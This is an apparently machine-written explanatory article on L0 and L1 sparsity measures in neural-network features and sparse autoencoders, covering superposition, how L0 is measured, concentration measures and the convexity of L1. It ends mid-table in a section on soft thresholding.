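# L0 and L1 sparsity in neural network features, and whether sparser features are easier to interpret

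## Activations, features and the idea of a sparse code

A neural network turns an input into an output in layers, and each layer passes on a list of numbers. A list is sparse when most of its entries are zero. The L0 norm measures sparsity by counting the non-zero entries, and the L1 norm measures it by adding up their absolute values. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a network does from its internal workings, use both norms to build and evaluate sparse descriptions of the activity inside language models. They hope that a description with few active parts is easier for a person to understand than one with hundreds.

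### Activation vectors, neurons and features

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer produces an activation vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token. The vector that runs from layer to layer has 512 entries in Pythia-70M, a small language model that interpretability researchers often study, and 1,024 in the larger Pythia-410M. Nobody assigns these entries a meaning in advance. Training adjusts the network's weights to improve its predictions, and any meaning the entries acquire is a by-product.

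The single neuron is the natural place to look for meaning. A neuron is one entry of an activation vector, in a layer where a nonlinear function acts on each entry separately. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Acting on entries separately somewhat encourages a network to represent concepts with individual neurons. Nothing similar encourages this in the residual stream, the vector that runs between layers. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why with a change of coordinates. Applying a random invertible matrix to a set of word vectors, and the inverse matrix to the weights that act on them, changes every entry but leaves the outputs identical.

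So most researchers look for directions rather than entries. A feature, in this usage, is a concept or property that the network itself represents, such as "this text is in French", and the usual assumption is that each feature has its own direction in the space of activation vectors. An activation vector x is then a weighted sum:

x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

Here wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is present, with zero meaning absent. The best-known support comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) tried something similar with an image-recognition network. They added its activation vector for a picture of an elephant to its vector for a picture of a pink ball, and the sum was close to the vector for a picture containing both. Across ten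 such examples, the effect was statistically significant in the network's activations and absent in the raw pixels. Ten examples is a small sample, but the result is consistent with the older work on words.

The definition of a feature is less settled than the formula suggests. Elhage and colleagues consider three options: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, or any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They lean towards the last, though they admit that it is slightly circular. The second would be awkward here because, if features are understandable by definition, no experiment could test whether finding them makes a network easier to understand.

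Some neurons are monosemantic, meaning they respond to a single feature, but many are polysemantic and respond to several unrelated ones. If a neuron fires on both French text and court citations, an activation of 2.0 doesn't show which is present, and anyone tracing the neuron's effect on later layers has to consider both. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) gives a real example of this problem in the residual stream, where the single entry that best tracked apostrophes carried different information at different levels of activity.

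### Superposition: more features than dimensions

One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of m dimensions has room for only m perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with m. A network could therefore fit many extra features into a layer by letting their directions overlap a little. This overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, the readings for its overlapping neighbours change too.

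Elhage and colleagues built a network small enough to show this happening. They invented the features themselves, so they knew the right answer. Each feature value fᵢ is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list f of n values into an activation vector x with only m entries, and then tries to restore it:

x = Wf

f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

W is a matrix whose i-th column is the direction wᵢ, Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged, b is a list of adjustable offsets, and f̂ is the restored list. Training minimises the squared differences between fᵢ and f̂ᵢ, each weighted by the feature's importance, Iᵢ.

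The smallest interesting case has two features and one dimension. The network can point the features in opposite directions, so that x = f₁ − f₂. If only the first feature is active, at 0.8, then x = 0.8, and the readouts are ReLU(0.8) = 0.8 for the first feature and ReLU(−0.8) = 0 for the second, both correct. If only the second is active, at 0.6, then x = −0.6 and the readouts are 0 and 0.6, again correct. The scheme fails when both are active at these values, because x = 0.2 and the readouts are 0.2 and 0 instead of 0.8 and 0.6.

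Sparsity makes the sharing workable because this failure is rare when features are seldom active. Two independent features that are each active on half of all inputs are both active on a quarter of them. If each is active on one input in a hundred, both are active on one in ten thousand, and a given feature comes out wrong on only 1% of the inputs where it is present.

The ReLU matters just as much, because it sets to zero the negative reading that one feature produces for the other. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, quantifies this effect for two features. As the features get rarer, the ReLU readout approaches explaining all of the variation in both, while the best linear readout explains half.

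With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that the arrangement changed with sparsity:

- When the features were dense, the two most important got a dimension each and the network dropped the other three.
- At 80% sparsity (each feature absent from 80% of inputs) the four most important formed two opposed pairs, and the fifth was still missing.
- At 90% sparsity all five were present, arranged as a pentagon.

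In a regular pentagon of unit-length feature directions, neighbours are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength adds about 0.31 to the reading of each neighbour. ReLU does not remove this interference because it is positive. A negative offset in b can cancel it, but it also lowers the readings of features that are present.

Representing another feature benefits a network but also adds interference. In a purely linear network, the interference always outweighs the benefit, so the network represents only as many features as it has dimensions. With a ReLU and sparse features, the benefit can outweigh the interference, and this change seems to happen suddenly. When Elhage and colleagues varied sparsity and importance in the two-feature case, the second feature jumped between being absent, sharing the dimension with the first, and taking it over.

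None of this proves that language models work the same way. The features in the toy network are sparse and combine by addition because the experimenters designed them that way. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes the toy network as a model organism, a setting designed to produce superposition. Elhage and colleagues wrote that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Later work is also cautious. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which extracts features from Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, takes the toy result to show that superposition occurs "in at least some situations". In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a broad review of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) place superposition in a chapter on the field's core hypotheses.

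Superposition was meant to explain polysemantic neurons, but they have other possible causes. Shi and colleagues point out that rotation alone is enough. For example, two features can be at right angles to each other while each lies halfway between two neurons. Both neurons then respond to both features, even though there are as many neurons as features and the features don't interfere with each other. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls superposition a widely accepted explanation and builds on it, but also cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arise incidentally, from noise or from a training penalty that favours sparse activity. Superposition is probably best treated as a working hypothesis. It has been demonstrated in small networks and is plausible in large ones, but whether it is the main reason neurons are hard to interpret is disputed.

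### From sparse coding to the sparse autoencoder

The method that researchers now use to undo superposition came from the study of vision and predates the superposition hypothesis. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field proposed that any natural image is a sum of a few elements from a large set. They minimized the squared error between an image and its reconstruction, plus a penalty that grew as activity spread over more coefficients. They tried three formulas for the penalty, including the absolute value, which gives the L1 norm, and all three led to similar results.

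They then learned 192 elements by minimising the cost on patches of 16 by 16 pixels cut from ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest. Most of the elements were small, localised edges with a definite orientation, much like the patterns that excite simple cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals. Principal components analysis, a standard method that finds uncorrelated directions of greatest variation, produced patterns that spread over the whole patch and mostly did not resemble those that excite any known cell. A longer paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997), examined codes with more elements than the input has dimensions. The elements of such a code must overlap, as features in superposition would inside a network.

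Others later applied sparse coding to word vectors, and by 2023 to the activations of language models. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to copy its input through a sparse intermediate list. The version of Cunningham and colleagues is among the simplest:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

x is an activation vector from the language model. The first line is the encoder, which turns x into the code c, a list of numbers that are zero or positive. Each entry of c is a latent. M is a matrix with one row per latent, b is a list of offsets, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The rows of M are the dictionary, the set of directions from which the autoencoder rebuilds x: the second line multiplies each row by the activity of its latent and adds up the results. The dictionary usually has more directions than x has entries. At twice the size, a vector of 512 entries gets 1,024 latents.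 Many other sparse autoencoders learn separate matrices for encoding and decoding, but the two steps are the same.

Training minimises a loss of two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the entries of x and x̂. The second is the L1 norm of the code multiplied by α, which the experimenter chooses. A larger α makes the code sparser but the reconstruction less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues fix the length of every row of M, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the second term by shrinking every latent and lengthening every dictionary direction, with no gain in sparsity.

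The encoder has the same form as the readout of the toy network, with M in place of Wᵀ. Elhage and colleagues could compare f̂ with the true f. Nobody has a list of the true features in a language model, so training can only compare x with x̂ and use the sparsity term as a substitute for checking the latents against true features. A latent is therefore a guess at a feature, and it may be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that fires almost only on apostrophes, which seems much easier to interpret than the residual-stream entry. But it does not fire on all apostrophes, and other latents respond to those in words like "we'll" and "don't", so it is hard to say whether the network has one apostrophe feature or several.

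### Why zeros give the coordinates a meaning

Sparsity could help with interpretation for a reason that is separate from having less to read. Suppose that an autoencoder is purely linear and that training minimises reconstruction error alone. Let Q be any rotation of the code, and Qᵀ the rotation that undoes it. Then

x̂ = Mᵀc = (MᵀQᵀ)(Qc)

The rotated code Qc, with a dictionary rotated to match, gives exactly the same reconstruction as c. There are infinitely many such rotations, and all have the same reconstruction error, so the meaning of any single entry in the code depends on an arbitrary choice of rotation.

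Zeros put an end to this freedom. Take a code with two entries, the first for French text and the second for legal text, and turn it by 45 degrees:

| Input | Original code | Code after a 45° turn | Non-zero entries | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French menu | (2, 0) | (1.41, 1.41) | 1 → 2 | 2 → 2.83 |
| English contract | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | 1 → 2 | 1 → 1.41 |
| French novel | (3, 0) | (2.12, 2.12) | 1 → 2 | 3 → 4.24 |

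Both codes hold the same information, and the rotation preserves the length of every vector. After the rotation, however, each entry responds to both properties, and both measures of sparsity get worse. Any other rotation has the same effect, except multiples of 90°, which only swap the two entries or flip their signs. A sparsity term in the loss therefore selects one set of axes, which in this example are the axes that match the two properties. ReLU already rules out some rotations, because it cannot output negative values such as the −0.71 in the second row. Under suitable conditions, theorems extend the argument to overcomplete dictionaries and guarantee that the sparse code is unique up to the order of its entries.

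The example works because French text and legal text rarely occur together in it. If the inputs were all French contracts, coded (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on, the result would reverse. A 45-degree turn the other way would give the sparser code (1.41, 0), (2.83, 0), and its nonzero entry would stand for "French and legal" together. Choosing the sparsest code selects the axes on which activity is most concentrated. Whether those axes match the network's own features, or concepts a person would recognise, depends on how the features occur in the data.

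Cunningham and colleagues found that their dictionaries reconstructed activations less accurately as they raised α to make the code sparser. Interpreting the latents can't explain whatever the reconstruction leaves out. This raises the questions of how much accuracy a code loses as it gets sparser and whether the added sparsity helps people understand the network any better.

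## How L0 and L1 are defined and measured

For a code c with n entries, c₁ to cₙ, the two norms are

L0(c) = the number of entries for which cⱼ ≠ 0

L1(c) = |c₁| + |c₂| + … + |cₙ|

Two short codes show how L0 and L1 differ. Code A is (3, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and code B has eight entries, all equal to 0.5.

| | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|
| Code A | 2 | 4 |
| Code B | 8 | 4 |

Both codes have an L1 of 4, but explaining B means looking at four times as many active entries. L1 can't distinguish them because a few large entries and many small ones can add up to the same total.

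### What each norm leaves out

In mathematics, a norm is a measure of length that meets four conditions. It is never negative, it is zero only for a vector of zeros, the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, and multiplying a vector by a number multiplies its length by the absolute value of that number. Chancelier and De Lara (2020), in *Constant Along Primal Rays Conjugacies and the l0 Pseudonorm*, note that L0 meets the first three conditions but fails the fourth. For example, ten times code A is (30, 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0, 0), which still has two non-zero entries. They therefore call L0 a pseudonorm, though most work on neural networks calls it a norm.

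The name comes from a family of norms. *Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing* (2012), an overview of sparse methods, defines the Lp norm as

Lp(c) = (|c₁|ᵖ + |c₂|ᵖ + … + |cₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

This is a true norm whenever p is at least 1. Setting p = 1 gives L1, and setting p = 2 gives L2, the ordinary length of a vector. As p falls towards zero, the size of a nonzero entry matters less. Without the outer root, the sum at p = 0.5 is 2.73 for A and 5.66 for B. At p = 0.1 it is 2.12 for A and 7.46 for B, close to their counts of nonzero entries, 2 and 8.

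L0 is easy to interpret because it ignores the size of each non-zero entry, but this also makes it awkward to use. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008), a study of fifteen measures from signal processing, criticises L0 for treating an infinitesimally small value the same as a large one. The derivative of L0 is also uninformative, because a small change to a non-zero entry does not change the count. Many training methods therefore penalise L1 instead of L0, which has the side effect of shrinking the active entries.

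L1 has the opposite weakness, since it depends on scale. Multiplying every entry of code A by ten raises its L1 from 4 to 40, although the same two entries are active in the same proportions. Typical activation vectors differ in size between models and between layers of the same model, and codes for larger vectors generally have larger entries. An L1 of 40 in one layer and 4 in another may reflect only this difference in scale.

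### Estimating L0 from text

The L0 that researchers report for a sparse autoencoder is almost always an average over tokens. Estimating it takes four steps:

1. Run the language model on a sample of text and record the activation vector at the chosen layer for each token.
2. Encode each activation vector with the sparse autoencoder.
3. Count the entries in each code whose absolute value is above a threshold ε.
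4. Average the counts over the tokens.

With a ReLU encoder, the threshold can be zero because ReLU produces exact zeros. Choosing a threshold is harder for a language model's own neurons, because many models use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that turns negative inputs into small negative outputs. For example, an input of −1 gives about −0.16, and −3 gives about −0.004. The output is almost never exactly zero, so if every nonzero output counted as active, nearly every neuron would be active on nearly every token.

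If the six zeros in code A were 0.01 instead, L1 would rise only from 4 to 4.06, but a strict L0 would jump from 2 to 8. Counting only values above 0.05 brings L0 back to 2, and raising the threshold to 2 lowers it to 1. Hurley and Rickard call the value of the threshold, ε, crucial and consider L0's dependence on it undesirable. Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, found the same dependence in a simulation of the visual cortex, where a higher threshold gave a higher share of inactive units.

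With a threshold, L0 again depends on the units of the activations. If every entry of the modified code is multiplied by ten, the small ones become 0.1 and all eight exceed 0.05. One solution is to set ε as a fraction of the layer's typical activation. A comparison between GELU neurons and sparse autoencoder latents still depends partly on how ε is chosen, so it helps to check whether the result holds at other thresholds.

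The choice of tokens matters too. Besides the text itself, a language model's input usually contains special tokens, such as a marker for the start of a document or padding that brings short texts up to a common length. The activation vector at the first position is often far larger than the rest, and its code can be unusually dense. Imagine sequences of 128 tokens in which the start marker activates 2,000 latents and every other token activates 50. Then the mean L0 is

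(2,000 + 127 × 50) / 128 ≈ 65

In this example, the start marker alone raises the average L0 by 30%. Leaving it out or taking the median gives an L0 of 50. Either choice can be reasonable, but two L0 figures are comparable only if both use the same rule and the same text, since a sample of computer code may activate more or fewer latents than a sample of news.

Mean L0 also doesn't show how much the number of active latents varies between tokens. A mean of 100 could come from 100 active latents on every token, or from 20 on half the tokens and 180 on the other half. In the second case, half the codes would be easy to read and the other half would be very long. The spread depends partly on the type of autoencoder. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), distinguishes TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of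 entries for each input, from BatchTopK autoencoders, which share a budget across a batch of inputs. Both can have the same mean L0, but only BatchTopK lets the count vary with the input. Reporting a few percentiles alongside the mean would show the difference.

### L0 and firing rates

The firing rate of a latent is the share of tokens on which it is non-zero. Firing rates describe latents and L0 describes tokens, but both come from the same table of zeros and ones. Let aₜⱼ be 1 if latent j is active on token t and 0 otherwise, with T tokens and n latents. The L0 of token t is the sum of aₜⱼ over all latents, and the firing rate pⱼ of latent j is the average of aₜⱼ over all tokens. Swapping the order of the two sums gives

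mean L0 = (1/T) Σₜ Σⱼ aₜⱼ = Σⱼ (1/T) Σₜ aₜⱼ = Σⱼ pⱼ

For any set of codes, mean L0 equals the sum of the latents' firing rates, even if the latents don't fire independently. An autoencoder with 32,768 latents and a mean L0 of 200 has an average firing rate of 200 / 32,768, or 0.61%.

Firing rates also show how much L0 would vary if the latents fired independently. Its variance would be the sum of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ), which cannot exceed the sum of pⱼ, the mean L0. With a mean of 200, the standard deviation would be at most √200, or about 14. A much larger measured standard deviation would mean that latents tend to fire together, which matters for interpretation because latents that always fire as a group may be parts of one feature.

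The average firing rate can hide large differences between latents. Suppose two autoencoders with four latents each are run on four tokens. In one, each latent fires on a different token. In the other, a single latent fires on all four tokens and the remaining three never fire. Both have an L0 of 1 on every token and an average firing rate of 25%, but only the first has latents whose firing distinguishes one token from another.

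Neuroscientists distinguished two kinds of sparseness long before sparse autoencoders existed. Population sparseness describes how few units respond to one input, and lifetime sparseness describes how few inputs one unit responds to. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* computes both for 256 model neurons responding to 1,000 image patches, and warns that they are "surprisingly poorly correlated" for some coding schemes. Zylberberg and DeWeese add that lifetime sparseness depends on the time scale of the measurement, and they consider it the more ambiguous of the two.

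L0 measures sparsity per input. But researchers who claim that sparser features are easier to interpret often mean that a latent with a narrow set of triggers is easier to describe, which concerns sparsity per latent. Lowering the mean L0 of a fixed set of latents lowers their average firing rate, but this could happen because rare latents stop firing while very common ones fire as often as before. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues note in *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark of over 200 sparse autoencoders, that researchers who look only at reconstruction for a given sparsity may miss high-frequency latents that nobody can interpret. A histogram of firing rates would reveal these latents.

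A latent that never fires is called dead. Dead latents add nothing to L0, but they distort averages taken over the whole dictionary. If half of the 32,768 latents are dead, the other half produce the entire L0 of 200, so their average firing rate is 1.22% rather than 0.61%.

Telling dead latents from rare ones takes a lot of text. If a latent fires independently on a fraction p of tokens, the chance that it stays silent through a sample of T tokens is

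(1 − p)ᵀ ≈ e^(−pT)

A latent that fires on average once in a million tokens has a 90% chance of never firing in a sample of 100,000 tokens, in which case it would look dead. In a sample of ten million tokens, that chance falls to about 0.005%. These figures assume that firings are independent, but rare topics come in clumps in real text, which makes a latent easier to miss. For example, a latent for a particular disease might fire fifty times in one article and nowhere else. The count of dead latents will usually fall as the sample grows, so it means little without the sample size.

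### Comparing dictionaries of different widths and scales

The width of a dictionary is its number of latents. Karvonen and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, at L0 values from 20 to 1,000, and say researchers typically study values from 20 to 200. An L0 of 50 is 1.2% of 4,096 latents but 0.08% of 65,536. Whether an L0 of 50 is equally sparse at both widths depends on what the extra latents do.

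They might be redundant. Replace each of the eight directions behind code A with two identical copies, and let each copy carry half the activity. The new code has sixteen entries:

(1.5, 1.5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

It rebuilds the same activation vector and L1 is still 4, but L0 has doubled to 4. The share of active entries is still a quarter. *Mathematics of Sparsity and Entropy* (2015) proves that repeating a vector m times multiplies its L0 by m. Dividing L0 by the number of entries removes this effect.

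However, dividing L0 by the number of latents is misleading if the extra latents are dead. Adding eight dead latents to code A leaves L0 at 2 but lowers the share of active entries from 25% to 12.5%. The code then looks twice as sparse, though a reader would notice no difference.

A third possibility is that the extra latents are more specific. A small dictionary might have one latent for French text where a larger one has separate latents for French menus and French novels. Only one of them fires at a time, so L0 stays the same, but each fires less often and has a narrower meaning. Each active latent also carries more information, since picking one latent out of 4,096 takes 12 bits and picking one out of 65,536 takes 16. Karvonen and colleagues imagine the extreme case, an autoencoder with infinite width and an L0 of 1. It could reconstruct every possible activation vector perfectly by having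 a separate latent for each, but it would explain nothing about how the vectors relate to one another.

So neither L0 nor the share of active entries is always a fair way to compare widths. The safest comparison holds the width fixed and varies L0. When the widths differ, it helps to report both L0 and the number of live latents.

Scale raises a different problem. If dⱼ is the dictionary direction of latent j, its contribution to the reconstruction is cⱼdⱼ. As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, this product doesn't change if the direction gets longer and the activity shrinks to match:

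cⱼdⱼ = (cⱼ/s)(s dⱼ), for any s > 0

Doubling the length of every direction turns code A into (1.5, 0, 0, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0). The reconstruction is identical and L0 is still 2, but L1 falls from 4 to 2. An L1 value is therefore meaningless unless you know the lengths of the directions. The standard design that Karvonen and colleagues describe avoids the problem by fixing those lengths during training. Another solution is to weight each entry by the length of its direction and add up |cⱼ|‖dⱼ‖, which stays the same for every s.

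Even when the directions have fixed lengths, L1 depends on the size of the activation vectors. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend that researchers making comparisons record how the inputs were centred and normalised, how long the directions are, and whether latents can be negative.

### Measures that combine number and size

L0 ignores the size of the active entries, and L1 confuses size with number. Several other measures ask how concentrated the activity is, so that a code with one dominant entry counts as sparser than a code with the same number of equal entries. Three common ones, written for codes with no negative entries, are:

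**Treves–Rolls** = (mean of cⱼ)² / (mean of cⱼ²)

**Hoyer** = (√n − L1/L2) / (√n − 1)

**Gini** = 1 − 2 Σₖ (c₍ₖ₎ / L1) × (n − k + ½) / n

In the Gini formula, c₍₁₎ to c₍ₙ₎ are the entries sorted from smallest to largest. Hoyer and Gini are 0 for a uniform code and higher for sparser ones, while Treves–Rolls is lower for sparser codes. *Creative destruction*, a study of simulated activity in mammal brain networks, explains that Treves–Rolls ranges from 1/n when a single unit is active to 1 when all units are equally active.

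For code A, the mean entry is 4/8 = 0.5 and the mean square is (9 + 1)/8 = 1.25, so Treves–Rolls is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. L2 is √10, which makes Hoyer (2.828 − 1.265)/1.828 = 0.855. In the Gini formula only the last two sorted entries, 1 and 3, contribute:

Gini = 1 − 2 × (¼ × 1.5/8 + ¾ × 0.5/8) = 0.8125

| | L0 | L1 | Treves–Rolls | Hoyer | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code A | 2 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.855 | 0.8125 |
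| Code B | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Code A with 0.01 in place of each zero | 8 | 4.06 | 0.206 | 0.845 | 0.797 |

All three measures separate A from B, which L1 could not do, and all three barely change when tiny entries raise L0 from 2 to 8. They need no threshold, so they suit GELU neurons once negative outputs are replaced with their absolute values. But without a threshold, they can also give a high sparsity score to a code with almost no zeros. Zylberberg and DeWeese describe such a case, in which a few units respond strongly and many respond weakly, so population sparseness is close to its maximum even though the share of inactive units is low.

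Treves–Rolls and Hoyer both depend on the ratio L1/L2, so they always rank codes of equal length the same way. Multiplying Treves–Rolls by n gives (L1/L2)², which acts as an effective number of active entries and never exceeds L0. It is 1.6 for code A and 8 for code B. *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* uses a related measure, (1 − Treves–Rolls)/(1 − 1/n), which is 0.914 for A and 0 for B. The same formulas can measure sparsity per unit if the entries are one unit's responses to many inputs.

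Hurley and Rickard used six criteria to choose between sparsity measures, four of which economists had first applied to inequality of wealth. If each entry in a code is a person and its size is that person's wealth, a sparse code is a very unequal society.

| Criterion | Change to the code | Sparsity should | L0 | L1 | Hoyer | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Move activity from a larger entry to a smaller one, without reversing their order | fall | no | no | yes | yes |
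| Scaling | Multiply every entry by the same positive number | stay the same | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Rising Tide | Add the same positive amount to every entry | fall | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Cloning | Append an identical copy of the code | stay the same | no | no | no | yes |
| Bill Gates | Keep increasing one entry that is already large | rise | no | no | yes | yes |
| Babies | Append a zero | rise | yes | no | yes | yes |

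Of the fifteen measures, only Gini meets all six criteria. Hoyer fails only Cloning, and two measures based on Shannon entropy meet none. L0 meets Babies only because Hurley and Rickard score it by the number of zeros, so that a higher score means a sparser code. Under the usual definition, which counts non-zero entries, appending a zero doesn't change the score. L0 then meets only Scaling, and L0 with a threshold doesn't meet Scaling either.

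Their results list the ratio L2/L1 as failing Rising Tide, which looks like a mistake. For codes of a given length, Hoyer increases with this ratio, so the two must pass or fail together. On their test pair, (1, 3, 5) and (1.5, 3.5, 5.5), the ratio drops from 0.657 to 0.637, as the criterion requires.

Gini's top ranking also depends on which measures Hurley and Rickard compared. Their fifteen did not include Treves–Rolls, but 1 − Treves–Rolls also meets all six criteria. Treves–Rolls equals 1/(1 + v²), where v is the standard deviation of the entries divided by their mean. A Robin Hood transfer reduces v by lowering the standard deviation without changing the mean, and Rising Tide reduces it by raising the mean without changing the standard deviation. The sparsity score falls in both cases. Scaling and Cloning leave v unchanged. Hurley and Rickard prove that any measure that meets Robin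 Hood, Scaling and Cloning also meets the remaining two criteria, Bill Gates and Babies.

The Hoyer measure fails only the Cloning criterion, which requires a code's sparsity to stay the same when a copy of the code is appended to it. This failure matters little for wide dictionaries. Appending a copy of code A to itself lowers its Hoyer value from 0.855 to 0.737, but doing the same to a code with 32,768 entries lowers the value by less than 0.2%. Hurley and Rickard also describe Cloning as arguable for some applications.

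The criteria also treat sparsity as concentration, which is not quite what matters to someone reading a code. For example, the Robin Hood operation could turn code A into (2.5, 0, 0, 1.5, 0, 0, 0, 0). Gini falls from 0.8125 to 0.78, but L0 correctly stays at 2 because the reader still has two latents to look up. If the small entries have little effect on the network, however, a reader could skip them, and a concentration measure may describe the task better than a strict count.

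L0 has a further advantage for sparse autoencoders, which is that it doesn't depend on the lengths of the dictionary directions. Treves–Rolls, Hoyer and Gini stay the same when every latent grows by the same factor, but they change when latents grow by different factors, as can happen when the directions change length. For example, if only the first direction behind code A becomes three times longer, the code becomes (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) for the same reconstruction. Treves–Rolls then rises from 0.2 to 0.25, Hoyer falls from 0.855 to 0.774 and Gini falls from 0.8125 to 0.75, while L0 stays at 2.

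## What mathematics says about recovering a sparse code

A sparse autoencoder has to solve two problems at once. It learns a set of directions, and it decides which of them are active in each activation vector. The mathematics is simpler if the directions are already known. Let the dictionary have n directions, d₁ to dₙ, each of length 1, in a space of m dimensions, with n larger than m. A code for the activation vector x is then any solution of

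c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₙdₙ = x

This is a system of m equations with n unknowns. Because there are more unknowns than equations, it normally has infinitely many solutions. The sparsest code is the solution with the smallest L0.

### Why the smallest L0 is hard to find

The obvious method is to try every direction, then every pair, then every set of three, and so on, checking each time whether some combination of them equals x. With 200 directions there are about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ sets of ten. A computer that checked a billion sets per second would need about 260 days to check them all, and about 50 billion years to check the sets of twenty.

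No known fast method finds the sparsest code in every case. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) note in their review of the theory, *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, that the problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for every instance would also give a fast method for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one.

Finding the sparsest code is at least as hard as exact cover, one of the standard hard problems. In one version of exact cover, we have 30 people and a list of possible three-person teams, and we must decide whether some choice of teams includes everyone exactly once. We can represent each team as a direction with a 1 for each member and a 0 for everyone else, and let x be a list of 30 ones. (Rescaling the directions to length 1 doesn't affect L0.) Each direction covers three people, so any code for x needs at least ten active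 directions. A code with exactly ten can't include any overlap, so its teams form an exact cover. Anyone who could always find the sparsest code could therefore solve every puzzle of this kind.

NP-hardness concerns only the worst case, so a fast method may still work for the dictionaries and vectors that matter in practice. One candidate is a greedy search called orthogonal matching pursuit. It picks the direction that reduces the error most, refits the weights of all the directions picked so far, and repeats until the error is small enough. Bruckstein and colleagues warn that it can fail badly, returning a code with m active entries when one with only a few exists.

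### How L1 makes the problem convex

The other approach is to minimise L1, which is convex, instead of L0, which is not. A function is convex if its value halfway between two codes is never higher than the average of its values at those codes. The codes (2, 0) and (0, 2) each have an L0 of 1, but the point halfway between them, (1, 1), has an L0 of 2. All three have an L1 of 2, so L1 meets the condition in this case.

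The L1 problem is convex, so a solution that no small change can improve is the best overall. An algorithm that makes small improvements therefore cannot get stuck at a worse one. The problem is also a linear programme, which standard software solves efficiently. Each entry can be written as cⱼ = pⱼ − qⱼ, where pⱼ and qⱼ are zero or positive. Minimising the sum of all the pⱼ and qⱼ gives the smallest L1, and both this sum and the equations for x are linear.

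The smallest possible example has one equation and two unknowns:

c₁ + 2c₂ = 2

| Solution | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.4, 0.8) | 2 | 1.2 | 0.89 |

The solution with the smallest L1 is (0, 1), and the one with the smallest L2 is (0.4, 0.8). Substituting c₂ = 1 − c₁/2 shows this. For c₁ between 0 and 2, L1 is 1 + c₁/2, which decreases as c₁ falls towards zero. For negative c₁, it is 1 − 1.5c₁, which increases as c₁ falls further. L1 therefore has a sharp corner at c₁ = 0, where it reaches its minimum. The square of L2 is c₁² + (1 − c₁/2)², a smooth curve with its lowest point at c₁ = 0.4. A smooth curve can have its minimum anywhere, so the minimum is exactly at zero only by coincidence. The corners of L1 are exactly where entries are zero, so minimising it produces exact zeros.

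The solution (2, 0) is as sparse as (0, 1), and (0, 1) has the smaller L1 norm only because c₂ has the larger coefficient. This is the dependence on direction length described earlier. If all the lengths are fixed at 1, the two solutions have equal L1 norms.

### Soft thresholding and shrinkage

A sparse autoencoder does not have to reproduce x exactly. Its loss is the squared error plus α times the L1 norm of the code, and the L1 term changes the sizes of the active entries as well as their number.

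Suppose first that the directions are perpendicular. Let aⱼ be the reading of latent j, the length of x measured along dⱼ. The loss then splits into a separate term for each latent:

(aⱼ − cⱼ)² + α|cⱼ|

For positive cⱼ, the slope of this term is −2(aⱼ − cⱼ) + α, which is zero when cⱼ = aⱼ − α/2. If aⱼ is less than α/2, this value would be negative, and the best choice is zero. Negative readings work the same way in mirror image. The complete rule is

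cⱼ = sign(aⱼ) × max(|aⱼ| − α/2, 0)

and its name is soft thresholding. Bruckstein and colleagues put a factor of ½ in front of the squared error, so in their version the threshold is the whole penalty weight and not half of it.

With a reading of 2 and α = 1, the term to minimise is (2 − c)² + c, and the best value is 1.5. It costs 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75, while the accurate value of 2 costs 0 + 2 = 2. Near c = 2 the squared error is almost flat, so a small reduction in c adds very little error but lowers the penalty at a constant rate. This is shrinkage: an L1 penalty makes every active latent smaller than it should be. The loss is the same for all latents in absolute terms, so it hits weak ones hardest:

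| Reading (α = 1) | Best value | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 83% |
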